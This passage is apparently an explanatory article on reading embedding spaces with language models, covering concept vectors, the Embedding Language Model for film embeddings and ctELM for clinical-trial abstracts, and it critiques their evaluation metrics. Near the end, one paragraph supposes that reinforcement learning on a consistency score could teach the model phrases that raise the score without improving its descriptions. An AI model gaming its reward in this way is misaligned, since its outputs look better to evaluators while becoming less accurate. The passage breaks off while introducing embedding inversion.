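# Explaining embedding spaces and concept vectors in natural language with language models

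## Embeddings, concept vectors and the usual ways of reading them

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, a user or a text. A learning algorithm sets the numbers so that simple arithmetic on two lists recovers a useful relation between the things they represent, such as whether a viewer will like a film or whether two documents treat the same subject. Film services, online shops and search engines depend on embeddings, and language models compute similar lists at every step. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with twenty to several thousand dimensions, and people cannot read it. Since 2023 researchers have trained language models to take such a vector as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. How useful those answers are depends on what information the vectors contain and how much of it older tools already extract.

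### Vectors from ratings

Matrix factorisation is the easiest case to work by hand. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes it as the most popular and successful approach in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. The data form a table with one row per user and one column per film, mostly blank because each user rates only a few films. The algorithm gives each user a vector p and each film a vector q, typically of 20 to 100 numbers. It predicts the user's rating of the film from the dot product p · q, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

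For example, a user at (0.9, −0.3) and a film at (1.0, 0.2) have a predicted affinity of 0.9 × 1.0 + (−0.3) × 0.2 = 0.84. For a second film at (−0.2, 1.0), the same user's predicted affinity is 0.9 × (−0.2) + (−0.3) × 1.0 = −0.48. In their two-dimensional illustration, Koren and colleagues interpret this number relative to the film's average rating, so this user should rate the first film above its average and the second below.

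Nobody enters these coordinates. The algorithm starts from random values and searches for the vectors that minimise

Σ (r − p · q)² + λ (‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)

where the sum runs over the known ratings r, ‖p‖ is the length of p, and λ sets how heavily long vectors count against a solution (a guard against fitting the noise in the ratings). One common procedure takes the ratings one at a time, computes the error in each prediction, and moves both vectors a little way in the direction that shrinks it. Genre, cast and plot appear nowhere in the formula. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, call vectors of this sort behavioural embeddings, since they come only from what users did.

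### Why a single coordinate has no readable meaning

The first coordinate in the example can't be read as "comedy" or "action", because training determines only how the vectors are positioned relative to one another, not how the axes are oriented. Rotating the whole plane by 90 degrees moves the user to (0.3, 0.9), the first film to (−0.2, 1.0) and the second to (−1.0, −0.2). The first film now has the coordinates that the second film had before. Both predictions are still 0.84 and −0.48, and no vector has changed length, so the formula gives both solutions the same score. The score is the same after any rotation, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) point out in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*

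Some axes still look meaningful. When Koren and colleagues plotted films on the first two factors of the Netflix data, one axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. These two factors were the most important in the decomposition, and ranking axes by importance presumably picked out one rotation from all the others. Koren and colleagues still allow that further factors may be "completely uninterpretable". *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026), which factorises shopping data for fashion products, likewise starts from the premise that single dimensions rarely match a clear concept.

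Embeddings also depend on the random values that training starts from. In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) trained the same model ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compared the top-ten recommendations from each run. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. Across three factorisation methods and five datasets, it ranged from 0.78 down to 0.05, with the lowest value on a dataset of book ratings. Rotating the whole embedding space would not have changed any recommendations, so the runs differed by more than a rotation. Gabbolini and colleagues attribute the instability mostly to unpopular items and inactive users, because training rarely updates their vectors, which stay close to their random starting values. A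 description of an obscure film's vector may therefore partly reflect the random seed.

### Cosine similarity

Many uses of embeddings set length aside and compare only direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the example, the cosine is about 0.87 between the user and the first film, and exactly 0 between the two films.

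Stretching, unlike rotation, can change cosines. Doubling the user's first coordinate and halving both films' puts the user at (1.8, −0.3) and the films at (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.1, 1.0). The predictions are still 0.84 and −0.48, but the cosine between the films rises from 0 to about 0.28. Whether training permits this stretch depends on the penalty. The formula above rules it out by penalising each vector's length separately. Steck and colleagues study another common version, which penalises only the product of the two sets of vectors, so every such stretch is an equally good solution. In an extreme case, they derive a valid solution in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. Their proofs cover linear models; they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but do not demonstrate it. The problem still matters here because much of the evidence on turning vectors into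 text consists of cosines, which are most meaningful when the model was trained using cosines.

### Vectors from text, and vectors inside a language model

Text encoders meet that condition. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from Google. The model first splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, then turns each token into a vector. Each vector reflects the whole input, because the network uses the tokens both before and after each position. The model then averages the vectors and applies a final linear map to the average, which yields 3,072 numbers.

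What makes nearby vectors mean similar things is contrastive training. Each training example pairs a query q with a passage p⁺ that answers or matches it, and the other passages in the batch serve as wrong answers. Leaving out some refinements, the loss for one example is

−log [ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the right passage and the wrong ones, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls as the query's vector turns towards the right passage and away from the rest. Google's team also trains the first 768 numbers, and the first 1,536, to work as shorter embeddings by themselves. So the order of the numbers has some significance here, though nothing attaches a name to any of them.

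A semantic embedding is computed from text about an item, such as sentences about a film, while a behavioural embedding of the same film is computed from ratings. This distinction matters because it would be less surprising for a model to recover sentences about the film from the semantic embedding, which was computed from such sentences.

Language models also compute vectors of the same kind when they aren't being used to produce embeddings. A model looks up a vector for each token (the token embedding) and passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector at every position. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. Turning an activation into a text embedding can take few extra steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, start from an ordinary language model, append an end-of-text marker to the input, and derive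 the embedding from the last layer's activation at that marker. Their largest model has 36 layers and produces embeddings of 4,096 numbers. These embeddings differ from ordinary activations mainly because the model is trained further with a contrastive loss, so that the cosine between two embeddings tracks relevance. An unmodified language model uses its activations for whatever it computes next, usually the prediction of another token, so two activations with a high cosine don't necessarily concern similar things.

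### Concept activation vectors

A concept with no axis of its own may still have a direction that combines the axes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a way to find such directions in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and tested it on image classifiers. To study how a network handles stripes, for example, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Some experiments used as few as 30 images from a search engine for the concept. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. Then she fits a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary in the activation space that separates the striped examples from the random ones as well as possible. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the striped side.

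The method carries over to any space of vectors with labelled examples. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer fitted CAVs to text embeddings from language models for concepts such as gender and religion. They scored a new text on a concept by taking the dot product of the text's embedding and the concept's CAV. The score shows where the text lies along the concept's direction, but not whether any later computation depends on the concept.

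For this second question Kim and colleagues use a derivative; the whole procedure is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. Write f(x) for the activation that a picture x produces at the chosen layer, v for the CAV scaled to length 1, and h for the function by which the rest of the network turns an activation into a score for some class, here "zebra". The sensitivity of that class to the concept is

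S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

S measures how much the zebra score rises, relative to the size of the step, when the activation moves a very small step towards "striped" and nothing else changes. If the gradient ∇h at some picture were (2, −1) and v were (0.6, 0.8), S would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a step of 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.004. A negative value would mean that extra stripes lower the score.

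S is calculated for one picture, and the TCAV score is the fraction of a class's pictures for which S is positive. The score depends only on the sign of S, so a score of 0.9 means that the nudge would help for nine zebra pictures in ten, but the effects could all be tiny. Kim and colleagues also point out that any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets. They therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

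The analyst has to choose a concept and find examples before computing a CAV, so the method cannot uncover a concept that nobody thought to test.

### Lists, pictures, scores and dictionary entries

Four other tools are in common use. All of them have known failures, and they differ in the form of the answer.

The simplest way to read a vector is to look up its nearest neighbours. A program computes the cosine or the distance between it and every other vector in the collection, then lists the closest items. The reader has to work out what those items have in common. Koren and colleagues give an example from an older kind of recommender, which finds neighbours directly from rating patterns. The neighbours of *Saving Private Ryan* might include war films, Spielberg films and Tom Hanks films.

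t-SNE and UMAP map an embedding space onto a plane. t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, converts distances in the original space into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on the plane so that the probabilities there match as closely as possible. UMAP, from 2018, links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph, then searches for a flat layout that preserves the links. Both methods produce a scatter plot that may show clusters, which the viewer has to label.

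A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from the vector, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Its accuracy on new examples indicates how easily a linear rule can recover that property. A CAV is fitted in the same way, but the analyst keeps the classifier's direction instead of its predictions.

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions, called dictionary entries, and approximates each vector x as a weighted sum of a few of them. An encoder computes the weights z, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Wz + b, where the columns of W are the directions and b is a constant offset. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero. The entries are learned without predefined concepts, so someone has to name them afterwards. Alfasi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 50 entries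 on product vectors of 20 numbers, and labelled the entries using product categories and a language model. Their version requires the first five entries to give a rough reconstruction without the rest, then the first ten, and so on up to 50. They report that the early entries came to represent broad product categories and the later ones finer distinctions.

No film sits at (0.4, 0.6), the point halfway between the two films of the example. The user's predicted affinity for it is 0.18, and its neighbours are the two films, at equal distances. A map would show it as a dot, a probe for "funny" would give it a number, and a sparse autoencoder would break it into a few weighted entries. None of these tools can take a question about what a film at that point would be about, or what sort of viewer would love it, and answer in a sentence. An ordinary language model can process the question but has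 no access to the point. Tennenholtz and colleagues, who went on to train a model that takes in the vector itself, observe that there is no obvious way to instruct a text-only model to describe an arbitrary vector. Typing "0.4, 0.6" into the prompt would hardly help, because a quarter turn of the axes changes both numbers and nothing else.

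## Film embeddings read by a language model

A language model's transformer takes vectors (the token embeddings) as input, so a vector can be given to it without typing out the digits. Tennenholtz and colleagues (ICLR 2024) trained a small network, the adapter, to convert a film's embedding into a vector that can take the place of a word in the prompt. They then trained the language model to answer questions about the film. They call the result an Embedding Language Model (ELM).

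Engineers had put vectors into prompts before ELM. In prefix tuning, for example, they train a few vectors only to steer the model towards a task, and put them in front of the prompt. In ELM, the vectors have already been computed for another purpose, and the aim is to find out what they contain.

The films come from MovieLens 25M, a public collection of 25 million ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 users. Tennenholtz and colleagues added a large body of text generated with Google's language model PaLM 2-L. To make a semantic embedding of each film, they joined its plot descriptions and reviews, passed the text through an encoder similar to Sentence-T5 (a Google model that turns sentences into vectors), and averaged the output. All the film results below concern these semantic embeddings; a separate ELM handles users' rating vectors.

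### One prompt through the model

One of the training prompts is "List 5 characteristics of the movie … that make it great", with the film's vector w in the gap. The words on either side of the gap take the usual route: each token x has an entry in the model's embedding table, the vector E₀(x). The film vector has no entry in that table and usually has a different length from the token embeddings, so it goes through the adapter instead. The adapter has two layers, which in the usual form compute

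E_A(w) = W₂ σ(W₁w + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of trained numbers, b₁ and b₂ are trained offsets, and σ is a simple non-linear function applied to each number. The output is a vector with as many numbers as a token embedding, but it doesn't have to match the embedding of any word.

The transformer's input is then E₀(List), E₀(5), and so on up to the gap, followed by E_A(w) and the embeddings of the remaining words. The transformer treats all these positions alike, so at each layer later positions can use information from the film's position just as they would from a noun's. The model produces a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The prompt doesn't contain the film's title or any other fact about it, so the model can give details specific to this film only by using w.

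The adapter also solves the problem that coordinates have no fixed orientation. If somebody rotates the embedding space by R, an adapter with W₁R⁻¹ in place of W₁ gives exactly the same output, and training can find either one. However, an adapter fits only the embedding space it was trained on, so an engineer who recomputes the film embeddings from a new random start would have to train the adapter again.

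### Training in two stages

Each training example consists of a prompt s, which includes the film vector, and a target answer with tokens o₁, …, oₙ. The loss for one example is

L = −Σ log p(oₖ | s, o₁, …, oₖ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the target. If the next word of the target is "horse" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, that word adds −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it would add only 0.69. Training searches for the parameters that make the average of L, over all tasks and all examples, as small as possible.

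The model has three trainable components: the adapter, the table of token embeddings and the transformer. Tennenholtz and colleagues started from PaLM 2-XS, a smaller model in the same family as PaLM 2-L. They first trained only the adapter for 20,000 iterations and froze the other two components. The error signal passed back through the frozen transformer to the adapter, which learned to place film vectors where the existing language model could respond to them usefully. They then trained all three components for another 300,000 iterations. Each iteration used 32 examples, and the two stages together covered the data roughly seven times.

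They justify the first stage with a toy problem in which the model should answer "one" to the embedding (1, 0) and "two" to (0, 1). The prompt contains no text, and the test data are the same as the training data. When they trained the full model from the beginning for over 100,000 iterations, it always ended up giving the same answer to both inputs, either "one" or "two". When they fitted the adapter first, the model solved the problem in fewer than 1,000 iterations.

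A likely reason, though this is a guess, is that an untrained adapter sends both inputs to arbitrary points that resemble no token embedding. The transformer can then lower its loss fastest by ignoring the vector and always choosing one of the two words, which leaves the adapter with little training signal. Tennenholtz and colleagues report the outcome but not the settings, such as the learning rate, that might have made direct training work. They write that the film model also needed both stages, but they give no scores for a film model trained with only one. The toy problem is therefore good evidence that direct training can fail badly, but weaker evidence that it must fail.

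### Answers written from the title

Film vectors come without human-written answers to questions like "who would enjoy this?", so Tennenholtz and colleagues generated the training targets with PaLM 2-L. They gave PaLM 2-L each film's title in plain text, in prompts such as "Write a long description of the plot of the movie The Derby Stallion (2005)", and instructed it to leave the name out of its answer. ELM received the same request with the film's vector in place of the title, and was trained to reproduce PaLM 2-L's answer.

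They built 24 tasks in this way, of which 19 concern a single film:

- Two ask for the plot, as a summary or as a long description.
- Ten ask for an opinion or an argument: a positive, a negative and a neutral review, a piece of criticism, a pitch to a producer, three attempts to persuade someone to watch the film and two to dissuade them.
- Two ask for five good or five bad characteristics, and one asks what kind of viewer would enjoy the film.
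- Four ask for a changed film, which should be funnier, sadder, scarier or simply better.

The other five tasks put two vectors into the prompt. ELM has to blend two plots, compare two films, explain why someone who likes one film would like the other, or name three differences or three similarities between two films that are close neighbours in the embedding space.

The variety of tasks matters because a model trained only to write summaries might learn a fixed mapping from vector to summary and be unable to answer other questions. But all 24 tasks share a weakness, because their targets contain what PaLM 2-L associates with the title, which is not necessarily in the vector.

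Some of the published samples have target texts with details that the film embeddings may not contain. For *There Was a Crooked Man...* (1970), the target names the director and three of the actors. For a pair of British dramas, one of the three common features is a rating of 7.3 on IMDb, the online film database. The embedded reviews may mention the cast, but an average of text vectors seems unlikely to preserve an IMDb score to one decimal place.

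Other targets are wrong about the film. *Houston, We Have a Problem!* (2016) is a Slovenian docufiction built on the myth that the United States secretly bought Yugoslavia's space programme. PaLM 2-L's target recommends it as a documentary about Apollo 13, with interviews with the astronauts. *The Mark of Cain* (2000) is a documentary about Russian criminal tattoos, and the target for a funnier version retells the story of Cain and Abel. Both targets fit the words of the title much better than they fit the film.

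ELM's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the training targets, given the vector. Suppose that among films with nearly the same vector, 30 per cent of the targets name the heroine Sarah. The loss is then lowest if ELM gives "Sarah" a probability of 0.3, and when it generates text it will call her Sarah about three times in ten. An answer such as "the vector does not determine the name" never occurs in the targets, so training never rewards it. Training therefore teaches ELM to fill gaps with plausible details, in the same confident tone as the details the vector supports.

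PaLM 2-L also seems to have written the embedded plots and reviews, so the vector and the target may share a mistake about a film. If the text behind the vector for *Houston, We Have a Problem!* was also about Apollo 13, an ELM description of a space documentary would be true of the vector and false of the film. That description would be correct for someone who wants to know what the embedding contains, but it would mislead a viewer choosing a film. A shared source would also make the task easier than it looks, because ELM would have to recover the kind of text that the same model family wrote.

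### Two consistency scores

Tennenholtz and colleagues wanted scores that would also work for a point in the space where no film exists, so that there is no correct description to compare with. Their solution is to send the generated text back to where it came from. Let o be ELM's answer and P the encoder that produced the film embeddings. Semantic consistency is

SC(o, w) = cos(P(o), w)

with the cosine as the measure of similarity. If a film has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder turns ELM's description into (0.8, 0.6), both vectors have length 1, and the score is simply the dot product: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The angle between the two is about 16 degrees.

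Behavioural consistency tests the text against ratings. For a film m and a set of users U, a ranking program ρ takes only ELM's text and orders the users by how much the film should appeal to them. The score compares this order with the order R of the users' actual ratings:

BC(o, m; U) = RankingScore(R, ρ(o))

For films, the ranking score is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of users and d is the difference between a user's actual rank and the rank the program gives. If four users' actual ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the program swaps the first two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

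The behavioural score is based on what people actually did, so in principle it is the more demanding of the two. In practice, a lot depends on details that Tennenholtz and colleagues don't specify for films, including how many users they ranked and what information the program had about each user. In the version for user profiles, they enter missing ratings as zero stars, and only about 0.25 per cent of possible user-film pairs in MovieLens have a rating. If the film version does the same and picks users at random, the score mostly reflects who rated the film at all, and hardly how much they liked it.

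### Results on the test films

For the human evaluation, Tennenholtz and colleagues generated 40 answers per task and paid 100 raters to judge them. Each rater saw reference text about the film, usually its plot, and ELM's answer. They rated on a five-point scale how consistent the answer was with the plot, how coherent it was, and how well it did what the task asked (for example, whether the negative review was in fact negative). The researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. The table shows some of the 24 tasks.

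| Task | Raters: fits the plot | Raters: coherent | Raters: does the task | Semantic consistency | Behavioural consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Long description | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Positive review | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Negative review | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Neutral review | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
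| Sadder version | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Pitch to a producer | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Blend of two plots | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Similarities of two films | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Differences between neighbours | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Common features of neighbours | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

Results for single films are mostly good. Semantic consistency is between 0.88 and 0.96 on all 19 tasks, and raters usually scored the fit with the plot above 0.8. The plain plot tasks matter most because they leave the least room for invention, and raters gave them 0.87 and 0.89. Raters would have to be very careless to give these scores to text about a random film, so a single vector evidently carries enough information for a model to convey the gist of a story.

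It is harder to tell from averages how much ELM's text preserves beyond the gist. The paper reproduces one rating form in full, which pairs the plot of *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* with ELM's attempt at a funnier version. The original has a cartoon rabbit, wrongly accused of murder, and a detective who dislikes cartoons. In ELM's text, a crime boss called Egghead kidnaps a scientist to get a deadly weapon, and a team of heroes that includes a rabbit, a fox and a bear defeats him. ELM's version keeps the talking animals, the crime and the villain with a terrible weapon, but loses the detective, the false accusation and the jokes. This is only one example, and a rewriting task invites changes, but the mix of correct themes and freely invented details is what one would expect from the training targets.

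The neutral reviews are a milder failure. Raters gave them a perfect 1.00 for consistency and coherence but only 0.56 for neutrality. PaLM 2-L's sample target for this task calls its film well-made and suspenseful and recommends it, so ELM may have faithfully reproduced training targets that weren't neutral. A perfect average is odd on a five-point scale and suggests that some averages come from few ratings, so small differences between tasks probably mean little.

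Comparing two films scored lowest by far, with 0.37 for consistency with the plots, 0.40 for coherence and 0.38 for whether it compared anything important. If the rescaling was linear, 0.37 corresponds to about 2.5 on the form, on the side of disagreement. Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute the lower scores on two-film tasks to the difficulty of handling two embeddings at once. That can't be the whole explanation, because blending two plots also requires two embeddings and scored 0.82 to 0.85, and naming common features of neighbours scored up to 0.93.

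The choice of films may be the cause. The comparison task used random pairs, which often have nothing interesting in common. In PaLM 2-L's published sample target for *The Power of Kangwon Province* and *Brick*, the similarity is that both are about young people trying to find their place in the world. A model trained on such targets learns to write sentences that fit thousands of films, and raters reading the two plots would have good reason to object.

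### What an unrelated film would score

The semantic scores look impressive partly because 1 is the maximum. They would be more informative next to a lower reference point. Suppose one takes ELM's description of film A and computes its cosine with the vector of an unrelated film B. If the typical result were 0.3, a score of 0.91 for the right film would be strong evidence. If it were 0.85, most of the 0.91 would come from the fact that both texts are about films. Tennenholtz and colleagues report no such figure, although it needs nothing beyond vectors they already had. (For user profiles they do show a random baseline.)

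It is likely to be high because the vectors of many text encoders crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Adding a large shared component to every vector has this effect. For example, two texts might have the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the first number is the shared part and the other two distinguish the texts. The distinguishing parts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of 0, but the full vectors have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.9.

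*Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports similarities of 0.4 to 0.7 between sentence vectors of unrelated content from the BERT family, an older group of encoders. Contrastive training reduces this problem. *SimCSE* (2021), which introduced a widely used form of this training for sentences, argues that the part of the loss that pushes non-matching texts apart also spreads the vectors more evenly. The encoder behind ELM resembles contrastively trained models, so its similarities for unrelated content might be lower than BERT's. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) argues that the reliability of cosine similarity depends on each encoder's geometry, and proposes a simple test for it.

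The closest evidence on Sentence-T5 itself comes from a programming contest in which entrants had to guess the instruction a language model had followed when it rewrote a text. According to a contestant's notes, *01 Business Understanding*, the organisers scored each guess by the cosine between its Sentence-T5 vector and that of the true instruction, then cubed the cosine because the plain cosine gave wrong answers too high a score. The same contestant recorded in *Iteration 07 pause and analysis* that submitting "Improve the text to this" for all of the roughly 1,300 hidden texts still earned 0.60. The average cosine behind a cubed score of 0.60 is at most its cube root, about 0.84, and may be close to it. Some teams reached 0.70, for which the same limit is about 0.89.

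So a constant answer, written without reading the text, scored within a few hundredths of serious attempts on the uncubed scale. *StyleRec* (2025), a benchmark for the same kind of guessing, also found flaws in the usual sentence-similarity scores. The comparison with films is loose, because instructions to rewrite a text are short and resemble one another, and ELM's encoder was similar to Sentence-T5 but not the same model. But ELM's answers also resemble one another, since all of them are English prose about a film, mostly in the style of PaLM 2-L. A baseline of 0.8 or more is quite possible, in which case the scores of 0.77 to 0.83 on the tasks with neighbouring films would be almost uninformative, and the 0.91 would be much less informative than it seems.

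Even without a comparison to another encoder, the published scores give reason to be cautious about semantic consistency as a measure. A sadder version of a film deliberately changes the plot, and raters gave it 0.59 for consistency, against 0.89 for the long description, yet semantic consistency is 0.91 for both. Positive and negative reviews make opposite claims about the same films, but their semantic consistency is 0.94 and 0.93. Descriptions of what neighbouring films have in common get the lowest semantic consistency of all, although raters scored them highly. Over the 24 tasks, the correlation between semantic consistency and the raters' judgement of fit with the plot is only about 0.34.

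The definition of the score may explain part of the confusion. In the main text, Tennenholtz and colleagues compare the re-encoded answer with the vector that went into the prompt. In an appendix, they describe comparing it with the embedding of the ground-truth text, and say the two are equivalent for films. That is true if the ground-truth text means the plot and reviews behind the vector. If it means PaLM 2-L's target for the task, a sad retelling is compared with another sad retelling, and the 0.91 is no longer surprising. But the score then measures how well ELM imitates PaLM 2-L, not how well its answer agrees with the vector.

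The encoder that made the film vectors also re-encodes ELM's answers, so details that barely affect its output barely affect the score. If the encoder barely distinguishes a heroine called Sarah from one called Grace, ELM can invent the name with almost no effect on the score. This matters less if the only question is what the vector contains, since a detail that leaves no trace in the vector can't be recovered from it. But a high score doesn't show that the details in a description are correct. A second encoder with a different training history would have caught some of the invented details.

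The blind spot would grow if the model were trained to raise the score. In an appendix, Tennenholtz and colleagues propose following the usual training with reinforcement learning that rewards ELM for the consistency of each finished answer, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this stage. They give equations but no results. A model trained this way could learn phrases that move the encoder's output in the right direction without improving the description. The penalty would limit this but not prevent it.

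The human ratings are better evidence because they don't share the encoder's blind spot. They are still limited, because the raters compared ELM's answers with reference text that probably also came from PaLM 2-L, and no raters judged the teacher's own answers or descriptions of the wrong film. The separate study of Amazon products was the only one in which raters also scored the original texts.

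### Whether the test films were new

All of this assumes that ELM had not trained on the films in the test. Tennenholtz and colleagues write that the raters' 40 answers per task came from films "not used in training". But they also say that they randomly sampled 1,000 examples for the test set and used the rest for training. Elsewhere they use "example" to mean one prompt with one target answer, and most films have many examples, so this split could put the same film in both sets.

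The size of the training run suggests how many. At 32 examples each, 320,000 iterations use 10.24 million examples. Seven passes would then mean a set of about 1.5 million, which is very close to 62,423 films times 24 tasks. Drawing 1,000 test examples at random from that set would yield about 42 per task, close to the 40 that the raters saw. Nearly every test film would also remain in the training data through its 20 or so other tasks. For example, ELM would have trained on a film's long description and then been tested on its summary.

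The two accounts agree if "examples" in that one sentence means films, or if the other examples of the test films were removed before training. Neither is implausible, and the explicit statement about the raters' films deserves some trust. The difference matters because, if the test films did leak into training, the model would have seen each test vector more than a hundred times, next to some text about the film, while all of its weights were trainable. It could then have memorized the plots and used each vector only to look up the right one. A random list of numbers for each film would have worked equally well for this, even though it would have contained no information about the film.

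That suggests an easy control, which is to assign every film a random vector, train a second ELM on those vectors, and test both models in the same way. For films that are really new, the second model could do no better than describe an average film. Its semantic consistency with the true embeddings would also provide the missing baseline.

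## The same method applied to clinical trials

Errors are easier to spot in a description of a clinical trial abstract than in a description of a film. An abstract gives the treatment, the number of patients and the result, whereas most questions about a film have many acceptable answers. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained an Embedding Language Model on embeddings of clinical trial abstracts. They published their code and replaced Google's proprietary language model with one that anyone can download.

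The abstracts come from PubMed 200K RCT, a public collection of reports on randomised controlled trials, with 190,654 used for training and 2,500 for the final test. Each abstract is in only one set, so the concern about leaked test films doesn't apply here. Some of the test abstracts may have been in the underlying language model's original training data, but the errors described below suggest that it can't reproduce them word for word from their vectors.

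### Parts and training tasks

The embedding model, bge-large-en-v1.5, turns each abstract into 1,024 numbers. A two-layer adapter expands these to 2,048 and then 4,096, the length of a token embedding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Meta language model that reads the prompt.

Ondov and colleagues leave Llama's own weights and token embeddings as they are, and adjust the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it:

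W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B has only r columns, and A has only r rows. Here r is 16 and α is 32, so the correction is doubled. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Ondov and colleagues apply LoRA only to the matrices that determine how strongly each position in the prompt draws on the others. The adapter has about 10.5 million trainable numbers and LoRA adds roughly 7 million, compared with 8 billion in Llama.

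The model learns five tasks:

- rebuild the whole abstract from its vector;
- write one named section, such as the methods or the results;
- summarise the trial in plain language;
- list five things that two trials have in common;
- list five differences between two trials.

The targets for the first two tasks are the real texts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the other targets from the full abstracts. These targets are therefore much better grounded than the film targets, which PaLM 2-L wrote from a title.

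To check the summaries, two physicians scored 60 texts for simplicity, accuracy, completeness and relevance without knowing where each came from. GPT-4o-mini had written 20 of them, human experts had written 20, and earlier evaluators had rated the other 20 as poor. GPT-4o-mini's summaries scored clearly above the poor ones and not significantly below the experts'. But with 20 texts per group, the test could easily miss a moderate difference, and the two physicians' scores correlated at only 0.52. Ondov and colleagues report no such check for the lists of similarities and differences, which make up about two fifths of the full training set.

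### How much training the model needs

The scores below measure semantic consistency, with the embedding of the target text as the reference. When the task is to rebuild an abstract, the input vector is the target's embedding, so the score is also the cosine with the input vector. For the summaries and lists, the score measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini.

| Tasks | Examples | Training | Abstract | Section | Summary | Similarities | Differences |
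|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190,000 | one stage | 0.83 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 190,000 | one stage | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 | – | – |
| 3 | 190,000 | one stage, two passes | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 | – | – |
| 3 | 190,000 | two stages | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 5 | 190,000 | one stage | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.2 million | one stage | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.2 million | one stage, two passes | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
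| 5 | 1.2 million | two stages | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

With 190,000 training examples, the model rebuilt abstracts equally well whether all of the examples were for that task or only a fifth were, with the rest for other tasks. More data improved results slightly on every task. Every task in the test was also used in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether five tasks are enough for a model that has to answer new questions.

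In their work on films, Tennenholtz and colleagues called it essential to train the adapter alone before the rest of the model. ctELM also converged with one-stage training, which fits the adapter and the LoRA corrections together from the start. On the small dataset, the separate first stage still helped, with two-stage training scoring 0.86 against 0.84 for two passes of one-stage training. On the large dataset, two-stage training scored 0.01 higher than a single one-stage pass and no higher than two. Two-stage training took 26 hours on one GPU and a single one-stage pass took 13, so Ondov and colleagues used the model from the single pass for their later experiments.

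So two stages are sometimes useful but not always necessary. The two findings may be compatible. In the toy problem behind the original claim, the whole model was trainable and could learn to ignore the vector. ctELM keeps nearly all of Llama fixed, so changing the adapter may be the easiest way to lower the loss. Ondov and colleagues don't report a run with all the weights trainable, so this explanation is untested.

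### Recovering a text by guessing and correcting

Rebuilding an abstract from its vector is a case of embedding inversion, the recovery of a text from its embedding. The subject began as a privacy question, because companies store embeddings of private documents on outside servers and may assume that nobody can read them. If φ is the embedding model and e the stored vector, the aim is to find the text

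x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

that is, the text x whose own embedding points most nearly in the direction of e.

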